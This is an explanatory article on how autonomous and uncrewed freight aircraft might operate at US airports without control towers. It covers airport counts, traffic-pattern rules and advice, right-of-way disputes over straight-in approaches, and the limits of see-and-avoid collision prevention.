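# Autonomous aircraft at airports without a control tower: planning safely when no one directs the traffic

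## Airports without a control tower, and why autonomous aircraft would use them

A non-towered airport, or uncontrolled airport, is an airport with no control tower in operation. Pilots there decide among themselves who lands first, which runway to use and how much room to leave. They fly a customary rectangular circuit around the runway, called the traffic pattern, while watching for other aircraft and announcing their position and intentions over a shared radio channel. Most airports in the United States and elsewhere work this way. Several companies now want to fly aircraft into these airports with no pilot on board. Such an aircraft needs some other way to see traffic, understand radio calls and predict what other pilots will do.

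Airports without a control tower include those whose tower has closed for the night. *Operational Integration Potential of Regional Uncrewed Aircraft Systems into the Airspace System* (Sievers, Sakakeeny and colleagues, 2023), a study from the German Aerospace Center and NASA, gives the example of Waco Regional Airport in Texas, where the tower is open from six in the morning until midnight. A pilot who lands there at half past midnight follows the same procedures as at a small airport that has no tower.

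### What a controller does

A controller in a tower puts arriving aircraft in order, assigns runways, gives each pilot permission to land or take off, and decides who gives way when two aircraft's paths conflict. The permission matters most on the runway, where a takeoff clearance guarantees separation from other aircraft, according to FLYING Magazine. In the air around many smaller towered airports, controllers must provide a minimum distance only to flights under instrument rules (explained below), and all other pilots still have to watch for traffic. Controllers at these airports do still tell pilots where they are in the landing order and answer their questions.

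At an airport without a tower, no controller watches the traffic or sets the landing order. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, sets out what pilots should do instead in its advisory circular *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023). The circular reminds pilots that the job of watching other traffic falls to them ("you are assuming this role"). Before entering a runway to take off, they have to check for themselves that nobody is about to land on it from either end. Arriving aircraft still have to land in some order, but the FAA asks pilots not to claim a place in it by announcing themselves as, say, "number 3 for landing", because sequencing is the controller's responsibility at airports that have one.

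Some of these airports have a ground radio station, called UNICOM, whose operator gives pilots the wind and a recommended runway on request. The operator has no authority over pilots and no duty to answer them, and the FAA sets no standard for what the operator tells them.

### How many airports have no tower

Published counts of American airports range from about 5,000 to about 20,000, and both are right because they count different things. The FAA's *National Plan of Integrated Airport Systems (NPIAS) 2025–2029* (2024) breaks down the landing areas that existed in April 2024, and the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers* lists 527 airport control towers. The share of airports with a tower is therefore about 10 percent using the lower count and about 3 percent using the higher one.

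| What the count includes | Number | 527 towers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Every landing area, public or private, including heliports and seaplane bases | 20,031 | 2.6% |
| Airports for ordinary airplanes, public or private | 13,144 | 4.0% |
| Public-use landing areas of every kind | 5,179 | 10.2% |
| Public-use airports for ordinary airplanes | 4,889 | 10.8% |

The total includes 6,185 heliports, and nearly three-quarters of all the landing areas listed are closed to the public. The last row is the one that matters to a freight company, and roughly nine in ten of the airports in it have no tower.

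Research papers give other percentages, usually without saying which airports they count. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Vinodh Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share without towers at 92 percent in the United States and 90 percent worldwide, which is close to the public-use figure. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on predicting flight paths, reports towers at only about 4 percent of roughly 20,000 airports. That would mean about 800 towers, far more than the FAA lists. The 4 percent fits the 13,144 airports for ordinary airplanes, so the paper probably combines a share from one count with a total from another.

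None of these figures measures traffic. Sievers and colleagues report that about 70 percent of American passenger flights operate from 30 airports. Traffic at the small fields is mostly general aviation, meaning private flying, training and other civil flying outside the airlines.

### Flight rules, airspace, runways and radio

Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under visual flight rules (VFR), a pilot needs weather clear enough to see by and avoids other aircraft by watching for them. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), a pilot can fly through cloud along a route that air traffic control has cleared, and controllers keep the flight apart from other IFR flights. Most of these controllers work in radar rooms that may be far from the airport, so an airport with no controller of its own can still receive IFR flights. Whenever the weather allows, American law requires every pilot to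 see and avoid other aircraft, even under IFR.

Each class of airspace has a letter that shows how much control applies, and classes G and E matter most at non-towered airports. Class G is uncontrolled, and controllers do not separate any aircraft in it. Class E is controlled, but controllers separate IFR flights only from each other. At a typical small American airport, class G covers the ground and the first several hundred feet, with class E above it, though at some airports class E reaches the surface. A descending IFR flight can therefore meet a VFR aircraft that has not spoken to a controller and is not required to.

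Runway numbers are compass headings with the last digit dropped. An aircraft landing on runway 8 points to about 80 degrees, slightly north of east. The same runway used from the other end is runway 26. Pilots generally choose the end that faces the wind. Agreeing on the end matters because an aircraft landing on 8 and another taking off from 26 would be heading toward each other.

They reach that agreement largely over the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF), a radio channel on which pilots announce themselves. The FAA recommends that arriving pilots start calling about ten miles out. A typical call, in an example from Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues, names the airport (Butler County), the aircraft (a Cherokee), its position three miles south of the field, and the pilot's plan to join the left side of the pattern for runway 8. Several airports may share a channel, so pilots are to give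 the airport's name at both the start and the end of a call. Some pilots make no calls, because procedures at American non-towered airports generally do not require a two-way radio. Germany is stricter at uncontrolled airports where IFR flights make approaches. It sets up radio mandatory zones there, in which every aircraft must carry a radio, although none needs a clearance to enter.

The other common source of information is ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its satellite-derived position, and one with ADS-B In can receive these transmissions. US rules require ADS-B Out mainly near busy airports and at higher altitudes, so many aircraft at small fields can legally fly without it. Engineers call an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position "non-cooperative".

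### One in, one out

Because the distant controllers look after IFR flights only, they handle them one at a time at an airport without a tower. FLYING Magazine's *One In or One Out* includes a controller's story of this happening on a clear day. The pilot of a Beechcraft Baron reports the airport in sight, but the controller turns the Baron away to wait about five minutes because a King Air ahead of it, four miles from the runway, has not yet closed its IFR clearance.

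The Baron is delayed because the controller has limited information about the other flight. At a non-towered airport, the controller clears a flight to the airport, and the pilot picks the runway. Radar service ends when the pilot changes to the advisory frequency. After that, the controller cannot be sure where the aircraft will touch down, or whether it will abandon the landing and climb away. A tower would solve this because a controller there could watch both aircraft and step in, as FLYING Magazine's *One in, One Out* points out. Without a tower, the safe assumption is that the first flight still occupies the airport until its pilot reports otherwise. In good weather, the pilot can free the airport early by cancelling IFR and finishing the flight under visual rules.

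In cloud, pilots can't cancel IFR early, so traffic slows. *IFR Operations at Non-Towered, Non-Radar Airports* (Jones, Williams and colleagues, 2003) reported that a single arrival or departure could take more than 15 minutes, which works out to fewer than four an hour. Controllers often release a departing flight on condition that it takes off by a certain time. If the pilot then goes silent, the controller holds other IFR traffic for that airport for up to 30 minutes past the deadline, under the procedures in the FAA's *Chapter 5. Air Traffic Procedures*.

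The practice is different in Australia, where IFR pilots at uncontrolled airfields receive information about each other and work out the spacing themselves. When they cannot see the other aircraft, Flight Safety Australia, the regulator's magazine, advises them to aim for at least 1,000 feet of height and five nautical miles of distance between them.

One in, one out helps an uncrewed aircraft flying under IFR because no other IFR flight will be using the airport, but it doesn't restrict VFR traffic. A release from the controller is not permission to take off, because the controller doesn't know whether the runway is free. AVweb's *Mingle with the Little People* warns instrument pilots not to assume that air traffic control knows about the local traffic or will keep them away from it. It quotes a pilot who "felt so lonely" after the controller signed off with miles still to go. Sievers and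 colleagues consider VFR aircraft, especially those whose intentions are unknown, the major hurdle at non-towered airports.

### Remote, automated and autonomous

The word "autonomous" covers at least three arrangements, and news reports mix them freely.

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft sits at a control station on the ground and cannot look out of the cockpit, so the aircraft needs an electronic system to detect and avoid other traffic. The pilot also depends on a radio link. NASA's *About Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles* explains that if the link fails, automation has to fly and land the aircraft without help. At a non-towered airport, the aircraft would then have to join the traffic with no human in charge of it, so even a remotely piloted aircraft may have to make its own decisions.

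In an automated aircraft with a safety pilot, the machine moves the controls while a person on board watches, ready to take over. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, plans a first product of this kind. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), the system handles everything from engine start to landing while the pilot monitors a touchscreen.

The most demanding arrangement is an aircraft that plans for itself. It has to detect that the airplane ahead is slow, decide whether to follow it or go around again, and revise its plan when another aircraft turns early. Most research on non-towered airports is about this ability, which a smooth automatic landing does not demonstrate.

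People use the terms "remotely piloted" and "autonomous" loosely. In October 2026 Reliable Robotics flew a modified Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque, an airport with a tower. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) used the first term for the flights, and *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) used the second. Both terms were defensible, since a second pilot was supervising from more than 700 miles away, but neither that pilot nor the safety pilot on board touched the controls. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a Caravan belonging to the air-taxi company Joby flew 3,199 miles without control inputs from its safety pilot, but the mileage alone doesn't show who or what decided when to turn and which aircraft to follow.

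### Why freight companies want small airports

Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues name three developers drawn to small regional airports: Reliable Robotics, Merlin Labs and Ribbit. What attracts them is mostly freight. (Merlin also has a military customer in mind. With the manufacturer Textron it has proposed a crewless version of the SkyCourier, a twin-engined cargo plane, which would carry about 6,000 pounds on supply missions, according to Ryan (2026), in *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*.)

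Sievers and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of cargo flights by regional aircraft in the United States covered less than 300 kilometers, often in small airplanes like the Caravan. Each of those flights needs a pilot, however light the load, and regional operators are short of pilots. NASA hopes that one person on the ground could eventually supervise several aircraft at once, but the research plan in its *PAAV Overview for RTCA SC228* still assumes at least one remote pilot per aircraft. Freight is an easier place to start than passenger service because an uncrewed aircraft without passengers will face fewer safety regulations.

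Small airports suit this business because they have room to spare and are close to customers, although enthusiasts tend to overstate the second advantage. The FAA estimates that 92 percent of Americans already live within 30 miles of a primary airport, one with scheduled airline service and at least 10,000 boarding passengers a year. Adding all the smaller airports in the national plan raises that to 99.7 percent, or some 26 million more people. Equipment is a harder constraint. Sievers and colleagues identified 780 airports in Germany, Texas and California that uncrewed cargo aircraft might use, but only eleven had the certified landing systems that the first such aircraft would need. Using the rest would require newer technology, such as camera-based landing.

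It is an open question whether the first uncrewed freighters should use non-towered airports at all. A quiet airport with a tower offers a controller and more predictable traffic. But airports get towers because they are busy, so an uncrewed aircraft that runs into trouble there is likely to disrupt more people. A non-towered airport is usually emptier, but its traffic is harder to predict. Sievers and colleagues compare the difference to that between self-driving on a highway and in a city, where other cars pull out of parking spots without looking. They expect uncrewed aircraft to need wider margins around VFR traffic than around IFR traffic, and so to fly longer routes. The problem may be harder for a fixed-wing aircraft than for a car, because it can't stop when it is in doubt.

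Suppose an uncrewed Caravan is ten miles from such an airport on a clear day. A distant controller has made sure that no other IFR flight is coming. One airplane in the pattern has announced itself by radio, another appears on ADS-B but has not made a call, and a third has neither an ADS-B transmitter nor a radio. The law governs some of what the pilots do, such as the direction of their turns and parts of the right of way, but much of the rest is FAA advice that they may lawfully ignore. If two aircraft turn for the runway at once, nobody on the frequency has the authority to send one of them around. The Caravan has to choose a path that stays safe whatever the other three do, and choose it early enough that they can adjust.

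## The traffic pattern: what is law, what is advice and what pilots do

Only a few short federal rules bind pilots at an American non-towered airport. They cover which way to turn, who has the right of way and, in very general terms, how much danger a pilot may cause. Nearly everything else about the traffic pattern, including its height and how to enter it, is FAA advice. Designers of an autonomous aircraft can reasonably assume that other pilots will obey the rules, but the aircraft has to be able to handle pilots who ignore the advice.

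### The circuit, leg by leg

Suppose a pilot is practicing landings on runway 36, which points north. After takeoff the pilot climbs straight ahead on the departure leg, then turns left onto the crosswind leg, at right angles to the runway. In its 2023 circular on non-towered airports, the FAA advises waiting to make this turn until the aircraft is past the far end of the runway and within 300 feet of pattern height. A second left turn leads onto the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway in the opposite direction, with the wind behind. An older edition of the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* places this leg between half a mile and a mile from the runway.

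The pilot stays at pattern height until the aircraft is alongside the threshold, the end of the runway where it will touch down, and then starts to descend. The pilot turns onto the base leg when the threshold is about 45 degrees behind the wing. If the downwind leg is one mile from the runway, that turn comes one mile past the threshold. The base leg runs toward the runway's extended centerline, and a last left turn puts the aircraft on final, pointing at the runway. The FAA wants pilots to finish that turn at least a quarter of a mile from the runway.

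The FAA defines the "upwind leg" as a path parallel to the runway in the direction of landing, separate from the departure leg. The Air Safety Institute, a pilots' training body, places it on the opposite side of the runway from the downwind leg and notes that pilots often use the name for the departure leg instead. A pilot who announces "upwind" could therefore be on either leg.

Pattern height is usually 1,000 feet above the airport. The FAA calls a common height "the key factor in minimizing the risk of collisions" at these airports, partly because pilots find it easier to spot aircraft at their own level. But different kinds of aircraft fly at different heights. Large and turbine-powered airplanes should fly at 1,500 feet or more, and ultralights at least 500 feet below the normal pattern. Helicopters may fly at about 500 feet, closer to the runway and sometimes on the opposite side of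 it. Gliders sharing the runway normally fly a smaller pattern inside the one airplanes use.

### Joining the pattern

The FAA recommends joining the pattern at the middle of the downwind leg. The pilot levels off at pattern height well before reaching that leg, then flies toward it at a 45-degree angle, which allows time to look over the whole pattern. Descending into the pattern is dangerous because one aircraft could come down on top of another.

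A pilot who arrives from the side opposite the pattern has to cross the airport first. An FAA leaflet for pilots (2022) describes two ways to do it. The first is to cross the middle of the runway 500 feet above pattern height, continue until clear of the pattern, then descend and turn back to make the usual 45-degree entry. The second is to cross at pattern height and turn directly onto the downwind leg. Either way, the arriving pilot should yield to aircraft already in the pattern. The direct crossing is quicker, but the FAA advises against it when the pattern is busy.

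Pilots disagree about which route is safer. A Canadian-trained pilot, in a letter in FLYING's *Pattern Entry Guidance*, objects that the longer route leaves the pilot briefly "blind to everything that may be happening in the pattern". The longer route also works only if pilots fly far enough out before turning back, and the FAA's diagram suggests about two miles. A pilot based at Auburn, Washington, reports in Aviation Safety's *‘in the vicinity of’* that most pilots using this entry there start their turn perhaps half a mile past the downwind leg. Seattle's controlled airspace begins a mile from that leg, so two pilots who meet in the turn have little room to swerve. This is one pilot's impression of one airport, but it shows how pilots can follow the recommended route and still be where others don't expect them.

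### Turning left

The FAA says it "does not regulate traffic pattern entry, only traffic pattern flow". In practice, flow means the direction of turns. Under *§ 91.126 Operating on or in the vicinity of an airport* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, pilots of powered fixed-wing aircraft must make all turns to the left when approaching to land, unless light signals or markings at the airport indicate right turns. Helicopters and other powered aircraft must avoid the flow of powered fixed-wing aircraft. The rule covers class G airspace, but the aviation writer William Dubois explains that the rules for the other classes refer back to it. Airports often set up right-hand patterns to keep traffic away from populated areas or to separate aircraft landing on parallel runways.

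Pilots and the FAA's lawyers have argued about this rule for years, so it is harder to program than it looks. In 2011 a pilot, Mitchell Gossman, pointed out that the recommended 45-degree entry ends in a right turn onto a left-hand downwind leg, which seemed to break the rule requiring left turns. The FAA's lawyers replied that the rule had never prohibited "maneuvers necessary to safely enter the flow of traffic".

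The FAA was stricter about pilots who circle to land after an instrument approach. In a 2009 letter, it had said that air traffic control could authorize right turns. In a letter to another pilot, John Collins, the FAA (2013) called this an error, because controllers do not control traffic in class G airspace. A pilot may turn right only if the approach guidelines for that airport or another regulation allow it, such as the one that lets pilots break rules in an emergency. Convenience does not justify a right turn, and the FAA cited the case of a skydiving pilot who lost his commercial certificate for 45 days after making improper turns because he was in a hurry to land.

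Two FAA diagrams have raised questions about whether pilots may turn right near an airport. In 2014 a pilot asked whether a diagram in the agency's instrument handbook, which showed right-hand circling turns, gave permission to make them. The FAA (2014) replied that it was only an illustration. The other diagram, in the *Airplane Flying Handbook*, shows a pilot crossing over the airport and then turning right to come back for the 45-degree entry. Jerrold Seckler, a flight instructor, argued in FLYING's *Traffic Pattern Entries* that this turn seemed to break the law. The magazine replied that the turn takes place outside the pattern. Seckler wrote back that the regulations mention only the "vicinity" of an airport, not the pattern, and that a turn within two miles must surely count. He liked the maneuver and only wanted the FAA to admit the conflict.

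Neither side had the wording quite right. "Vicinity" appears in the title and opening paragraph of § 91.126, but the paragraph on turns applies to pilots "approaching to land" and gives no distance. In its 2023 circular, the FAA writes that the left-turn rule does not bind aircraft outside the pattern, and gives the example of an aircraft crossing above pattern height. That supports the magazine, though the circular is not law either. The 2011 letter also gives the magazine some support, but Gossman had asked only about the last 45 degrees of turn, while Seckler was asking about all 270. Anyone who programs an aircraft to "turn left near the airport" still has to decide what distance counts as "near".

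### Right of way

The eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* is the law on priority. It starts with the duty to see and avoid other aircraft, which applies even to a pilot who has the right of way. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rule doesn't specify a distance for human pilots.

Paragraph (g) contains two rules for landing. An aircraft on final approach has the right of way over others in flight or on the ground. When two or more aircraft are approaching to land, the lower one goes first, but its pilot may not use this rule to cut in front of an aircraft on final or to overtake it. More general rules apply to aircraft that meet anywhere. If two of the same category converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. An aircraft being overtaken has priority over the one behind. Gliders have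 priority over powered aircraft, balloons over every other category, and an aircraft in distress over all other traffic.

The eCFR's *§ 91.13 Careless or reckless operation* is a catch-all rule against flying carelessly or recklessly "so as to endanger the life or property of another". It doesn't list which actions count.

That vagueness gives some of the FAA's advice more force than it first appears to have. In its 2023 circular, the FAA states at the start that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law", but later warns that failing to follow its radio procedures has contributed to near collisions and "could be considered careless and reckless operation". It even calls those procedures "required" for aircraft with radios, although § 91.126 requires radio contact only at airports with a working tower. A pilot who skips a call breaks no specific rule but may have trouble explaining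 the omission after an accident.

Sloan's *Collision Avoidance at Nontowered Airports* (c. 2000) describes two American civil judgments that accepted FAA advisory circulars as evidence of the standard of care pilots owe one another. A freight company whose aircraft did not follow the recommended entry might therefore avoid a fine but still lose a lawsuit.

### Straight-in approaches

In a straight-in approach, the pilot skips most of the circuit, lines up with the runway several miles out and flies directly to it. Many instrument approaches also end this way, so it's the natural way for an uncrewed freighter to arrive, but it brings the freighter in behind aircraft that are turning from base to final.

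The FAA has become less accepting of straight-in approaches. Its 2018 circular encouraged the standard pattern but accepted that pilots would sometimes fly straight in, for example at the end of an instrument approach. It also stated that an aircraft on a long visual straight-in "never enters the traffic pattern" unless it goes around or takes off again after touching down. The 2023 version omits that statement. The FAA now "does not recommend" a straight-in approach in good weather when other aircraft are in the pattern, because of the risk of a midair collision, and elsewhere in the circular it discourages visual straight-ins in general. It advises pilots who fly one anyway to announce themselves between eight and about ten miles out and coordinate with the other traffic. Geil's *FAA updates nontowered flight operations AC* links the change to a series of fatal midair collisions, including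 one at Winter Haven, Florida.

In its one sentence on who goes first, the 2023 circular says that pilots flying straight in have no "particular priority" over those already in the pattern and that § 91.113(g) still applies to them. (*FAA Updates Non-towered Airport Ops Guidelines*, a news report in the trade publication AIN, quoted the circular without the word "particular", which makes it sound much firmer.) But the circular can't override § 91.113(g), which gives priority to aircraft on final, however they got there. An aircraft already on final from a straight-in approach therefore has the right of way over one on base.

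The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read the circular as giving pilots no extra priority for flying straight in. The ordinary rules then apply, and priority depends on where final begins, which section 91.113 doesn't define. In an appendix to the circular, the FAA describes final as running "from the base leg to the runway", so an aircraft five miles out would not yet be on final if others were turning base at one mile. But that description accompanies a diagram of terms in a document without legal force, and the position of the base leg depends on where the pilots in the pattern fly it.

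Pilots disagree about straight-in approaches. Beckett (2025), in *But I had the right of way…I think*, argues that they are legal but a bad idea, and that pilots "do it all the time". One of his readers replied that an aircraft four to ten miles out is on approach, not on final. Another insisted that straight-in traffic must always give way. A third, who had been flying for 48 years, thought the pilots in the pattern were the real nuisance and found straight-ins easier to manage.

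Some case law exists, but it concerns turns. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, addressed the question in its *Order Denying Reconsideration* (1992). Airline pilot John Boardman had turned right onto final at Kotzebue, Alaska, between one and two miles from the runway, and argued that this was a straight-in approach. The board held that a pilot must make any turn onto a straight-in far enough out to avoid interfering with the normal pattern, and that Boardman had to prove he had done so. Under an earlier decision, the approach also may not deviate more than 30 degrees from the runway's line. According to Sloan, Boardman's penalty was a 25-day suspension, and another captain received 20 days for a right turn about three miles out that forced both his own aircraft and another to change course. These cases put the burden of proof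 on the pilot who skips the pattern, but they interpret the left-turn rule and don't establish who has the right of way once an aircraft is lined up.

### Fourteen seconds apart

Suppose two airplanes are heading for the same runway on a calm day. Aircraft A is on a left-hand downwind leg, opposite the runway threshold. It has one nautical mile (nm) left to fly downwind at 90 knots (nm per hour), then 1 nm of base at 80 knots and 1 nm of final at 70 knots. The three legs take 40, 45 and 51 seconds, about 136 in all. Aircraft B is 5 nm out on a straight-in approach at 120 knots, and needs 150 seconds. If neither pilot changes speed or path to avoid the other, B reaches the threshold 14 seconds after A.

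The gap is larger earlier in the approach. When A turns onto base, B is still 3.7 nm from the runway. When A turns onto final, B is about 1.2 nm behind it and flying 50 knots faster. By the time A crosses the threshold, B is less than half a nautical mile back, and A still has to slow down and leave the runway. One of them needs to give way, and the rules do not all give priority to the same aircraft.

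| Rule or advice | Force | Who goes first | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on final have priority, § 91.113(g) | Law | B, if five miles out counts as final | The rule does not define where final begins |
| The lower aircraft has priority, § 91.113(g) | Law | Probably A | A may not cut in front of an aircraft on final |
| The aircraft on the right has priority, § 91.113(d) | Law | B, while A is on base | Applies only at about the same height |
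| The aircraft being overtaken has priority, § 91.113(f) | Law | A, once both are on final | B is already close behind and closing |
| See and avoid, § 91.113(b); no reckless flying, § 91.13 | Law | Neither | Both pilots must prevent a collision |
| No "particular priority" for straight-ins, 2023 circular | Advice | Neither | Sends the reader back to § 91.113(g) |

The answer in the second row is "probably" because it depends on B's approach path. On a normal three-degree descent, B would be about 1,600 feet above the runway at five miles, while A is at 1,000. If B's pilot came in unusually low, the answer could change.

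So the right of way depends mainly on whether B is on final at the start. If it is, A has to wait. Otherwise A may go first because it is lower, and B has to stay behind once A is established on final. Neither pilot can look up the answer in the regulations, and each can sincerely believe the other should yield. The right of way is even less clear if one of the aircraft has no pilot on board. The FAA writes in the circular that a drone's remote pilot "must always yield right-of-way to a manned aircraft". But it refers readers to the rules for small drones, and § 91.113 contains no such exception for an uncrewed Caravan.

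Giving way is easy enough if one pilot decides early. If the pilots want a minute between landings, A could fly about 0.8 nm farther downwind before turning and land after B. B could instead follow A, but would have to average about 92 knots rather than 120, which is too slow for many business jets. B's pilot could also break off the approach and join the pattern, which the FAA suggests may be safest for pilots practicing instrument approaches. Warren Webb, one of Beckett's readers, describes resolving a conflict at an airport in Connecticut by extending his downwind leg to let a jet pass after its pilot announced a straight-in approach.

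In an account published by General Aviation News (2022), a pilot flying straight in at 105 knots announced the approach at ten, five and two miles. The pilot of the only other aircraft, who was practicing landings in a very tight pattern, turned base right after the two-mile call, said there was "lots of room" and came out perhaps 1,500 feet ahead. The pilot behind cut the power and lowered full flaps, and the distance still shrank. The account gives only one side, but in it both pilots had used the radio and each knew where the other was, yet they disagreed about whether there was room.

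### Why pilots fly different circuits

Fourteen seconds is also less than the ordinary variation between one circuit and the next. Each extra mile A flies downwind adds another mile to its final, so if A's pilot turned base six seconds late, the two airplanes would reach the threshold at the same time. Flying the downwind leg 0.3 nm farther from the runway would have the same effect.

Aircraft type makes as much difference. Another of Beckett's readers points out that some antique airplanes fly final at about 52 knots. If A were one of them, its last mile would take 18 seconds longer and it would arrive just after B instead of before. A 15-knot headwind on final would widen the gap to about 26 seconds, because it would slow B all the way in but speed A up on the downwind leg before slowing it on final. Pilots also adjust their circuits to suit the traffic ahead, so one slow airplane can stretch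 the pattern for everyone behind it.

Local conditions add to this. Sloan gives the example of Ephrata, Washington, where the airport directory listed an airplane pattern at 800 feet, an ultralight pattern at 250 feet and a right-hand pattern on one runway. It also listed heavy glider traffic in season, crop dusters, aerobatics over the center of the field and a Navy carrier deck painted on a runway.

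Measurements of how closely pilots follow the recommended pattern are hard to find. The closest substitute is Sloan's survey of what instructors taught. At two refresher courses in western Washington in 1999 and 2000, 78 instructors returned drawings of how they taught students to enter a left-hand pattern from either side of the airport. For arrivals from the far side, 43 taught crossing above pattern height and then maneuvering to the 45-degree entry, though they disagreed about how far above. Another 21 taught crossing at pattern height and turning straight onto the downwind leg. Twelve answers were variations, some of which Sloan found frightening. Eight showed the aircraft flying outward at 45 degrees while descending to pattern height, into the path of aircraft climbing away from the airport.

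The survey is small, old and limited to volunteers from one region, and it covered what instructors taught, not how pilots flew. The FAA has since recommended both of the main methods, so the 21 instructors who taught the direct crossing look less unorthodox now. The survey does suggest that pilots who deviate from the standard are often doing what an instructor taught them. An FAA manager told Sloan that even the agency's own staff were split by how they had been trained. Those who had learned the direct crossing considered it safe, and those whose instructors had called it dangerous opposed it.

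The FAA has reasons not to try to end the variety with stricter rules. Sloan quotes an FAA writer who explained in 1997 that the procedures are only recommendations because pilots need flexibility to cope with "changing wind conditions, intrusion of other traffic, and other possible emergencies". For instance, a pilot who expects turbulence on the pattern side of the runway may do better to fly straight in. AVweb's *Pattern Wars*, a column on the 2023 circular, argues that business jets trying to fit into a pattern full of small airplanes can create more chaos than a well-announced straight-in approach. If the jet's pilot starts making radio calls eight miles out, the other pilots have time to adjust. The columnist expected pilots to ignore the new advice and thought most were courteous enough to manage, but he also recalled a Citation jet that flew past on final without a radio call while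 he was on base.

The circular's advice suits a courteous human pilot but is less helpful to a machine, which can't tell from it how much room the next pilot will leave. AOPA, the American pilots' association, advises pilots in the pattern to assume that someone may be coming straight in. It also advises them to level the wings briefly on base and check both the extended final and the opposite base leg. An autonomous aircraft can make the same assumption whatever it concludes about the right of way.

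Canadian rules leave pilots a little less discretion. Under the late-1990s regulations Sloan quotes, pilots must either conform to the pattern formed by other aircraft or avoid it. They must also land into the wind where practicable and keep listening on the radio. Pilots could join the circuit straight in to the downwind, base or final leg at airports busy enough to have a mandatory radio frequency, if they could get airport information over it. Elsewhere they were to approach from the upwind side, or join the downwind leg only if certain there was no conflict. The Canadian-trained pilot in FLYING had learned, more than 50 years earlier, to cross the middle of the runway at circuit height as the standard entry. The FAA treats that entry as an alternative for quiet periods.

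## Seeing other aircraft and keeping clear of them

Right-of-way rules help only if pilots know about each other, and pilots looking out of the window often fail to see other aircraft. An aircraft with no pilot on board needs sensors to detect other aircraft and software to determine when they are too close.

### How long a pilot has to react

Two light airplanes flying straight at each other at 90 knots each close at 180 knots, or one nautical mile every 20 seconds, so pilots who first see each other a mile apart have 20 seconds before they collide. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), an advisory circular, includes a table of typical reaction times, originally from the US Navy. A pilot takes about a second to see the object and recognize it as an aircraft, five seconds to realize that it is on a collision course, four to decide which way to turn and less than half a second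 to move the controls. The airplane then takes two seconds to respond. The total is 12.5 seconds, which leaves 7.5 for the airplanes to get out of each other's way. If the pilots first see each other at 0.6 miles, they have no time left.

Other aircraft are also hard to spot. At one mile, the 36-foot wingspan of a Cessna 172 spans about a third of a degree, less than the width of the full moon, and the fuselage spans about a tenth of that. An aircraft on a collision course stays at the same place on the windshield, so no movement catches the eye. Its apparent size doubles between 20 and 10 seconds before impact, doubles again in the next five seconds, and keeps doubling at shorter and shorter intervals. The FAA calls this the "blossom effect" and warns that a squashed bug on the windshield can hide the other airplane until it is too late.

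The eye can identify distant objects only within a cone of 10 to 15 degrees, so the FAA advises pilots to move their gaze no more than 10 degrees at a time and to pause for at least a second at each stop. At that rate, one sweep from wingtip to wingtip takes 18 of the 20 seconds available. Parts of the airplane also block the view. A high wing hides the sky above, and a low wing hides what is below, so the worst arrangement is a low-wing airplane above a high-wing one. This can easily happen when two airplanes descend toward the same runway.

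Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, put numbers on this with an updated version of a formula from the 1980s. It gives the chance per second that a pilot spots another aircraft:

λ = β × (A / r²) × e^(−2.996 r / R)

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance and R is the visibility. With the constant 2.996, the aircraft's contrast against the sky falls to 5 percent at the limit of visibility. The term β measures how effectively the pilot searches, and researchers estimate it from flight tests.

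A Cessna 172 seen from the front has a visible area of 110 square feet, about a quarter of its area from directly above. With five nautical miles of visibility and the flight-test value of β (17,000), a pilot has about a 3 percent chance per second of spotting it at one mile. Over a head-on approach at 180 knots, the pilot has a little under a 50 percent chance of spotting it by the time 12.5 seconds remain. With the lowest β tested, a quarter of the flight-test value, the chance is about 15 percent. If two pilots search independently, the chance that at least one spots the other's aircraft by then is still only about 28 to 73 percent, depending on β.

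Underhill and colleagues also simulated complete encounters in which both pilots could look and turn away. They counted near midair collisions, which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In visibility close to the legal minimum, looking and turning away reduced these to between 0.4 and 24 percent of the number expected if nobody had reacted. The researchers point out that these results are probably too optimistic. Once a simulated pilot had seen the other aircraft, software with perfect knowledge of its position and speed chose the maneuver. The simulation also left out the area around airports, where pilots are busiest. Even so, some near collisions happened only because a pilot had turned to avoid the other aircraft.

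### How often aircraft collide

Midair collisions are rare. AOPA's *Safety Spotlight* gives an average of eight a year in American general aviation over some 25 million annual flight hours, or about one every three million hours. Katz and colleagues put the rate at one in four million hours, about 160 times the rate for passenger jets. The *Midair Collision Report* from GAJSC, a joint government and industry safety committee, counts 43 collisions and 79 deaths between 2016 and 2021. AOPA's article describes only two of the eight yearly collisions as fatal, which is hard to reconcile with 79 deaths in six years because each fatal collision would have had to kill more than six people on average.

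Estimates of how many collisions happen near airports differ. A General Aviation News article cites MIT research that placed 59 percent of collisions and 64 percent of near misses in the airport environment, mostly in the traffic pattern. AvBrief's *On the Record*, a count by the aircraft owner and retired engineer Ron Wanttaja, found 144 collisions in federal accident records for 2008 to 2020, with less than a third in the pattern. Part of the difference probably arises because an aircraft can be near an airport without being in the pattern. Wanttaja's count also includes formation flights, gliders in competitions and a few drones.

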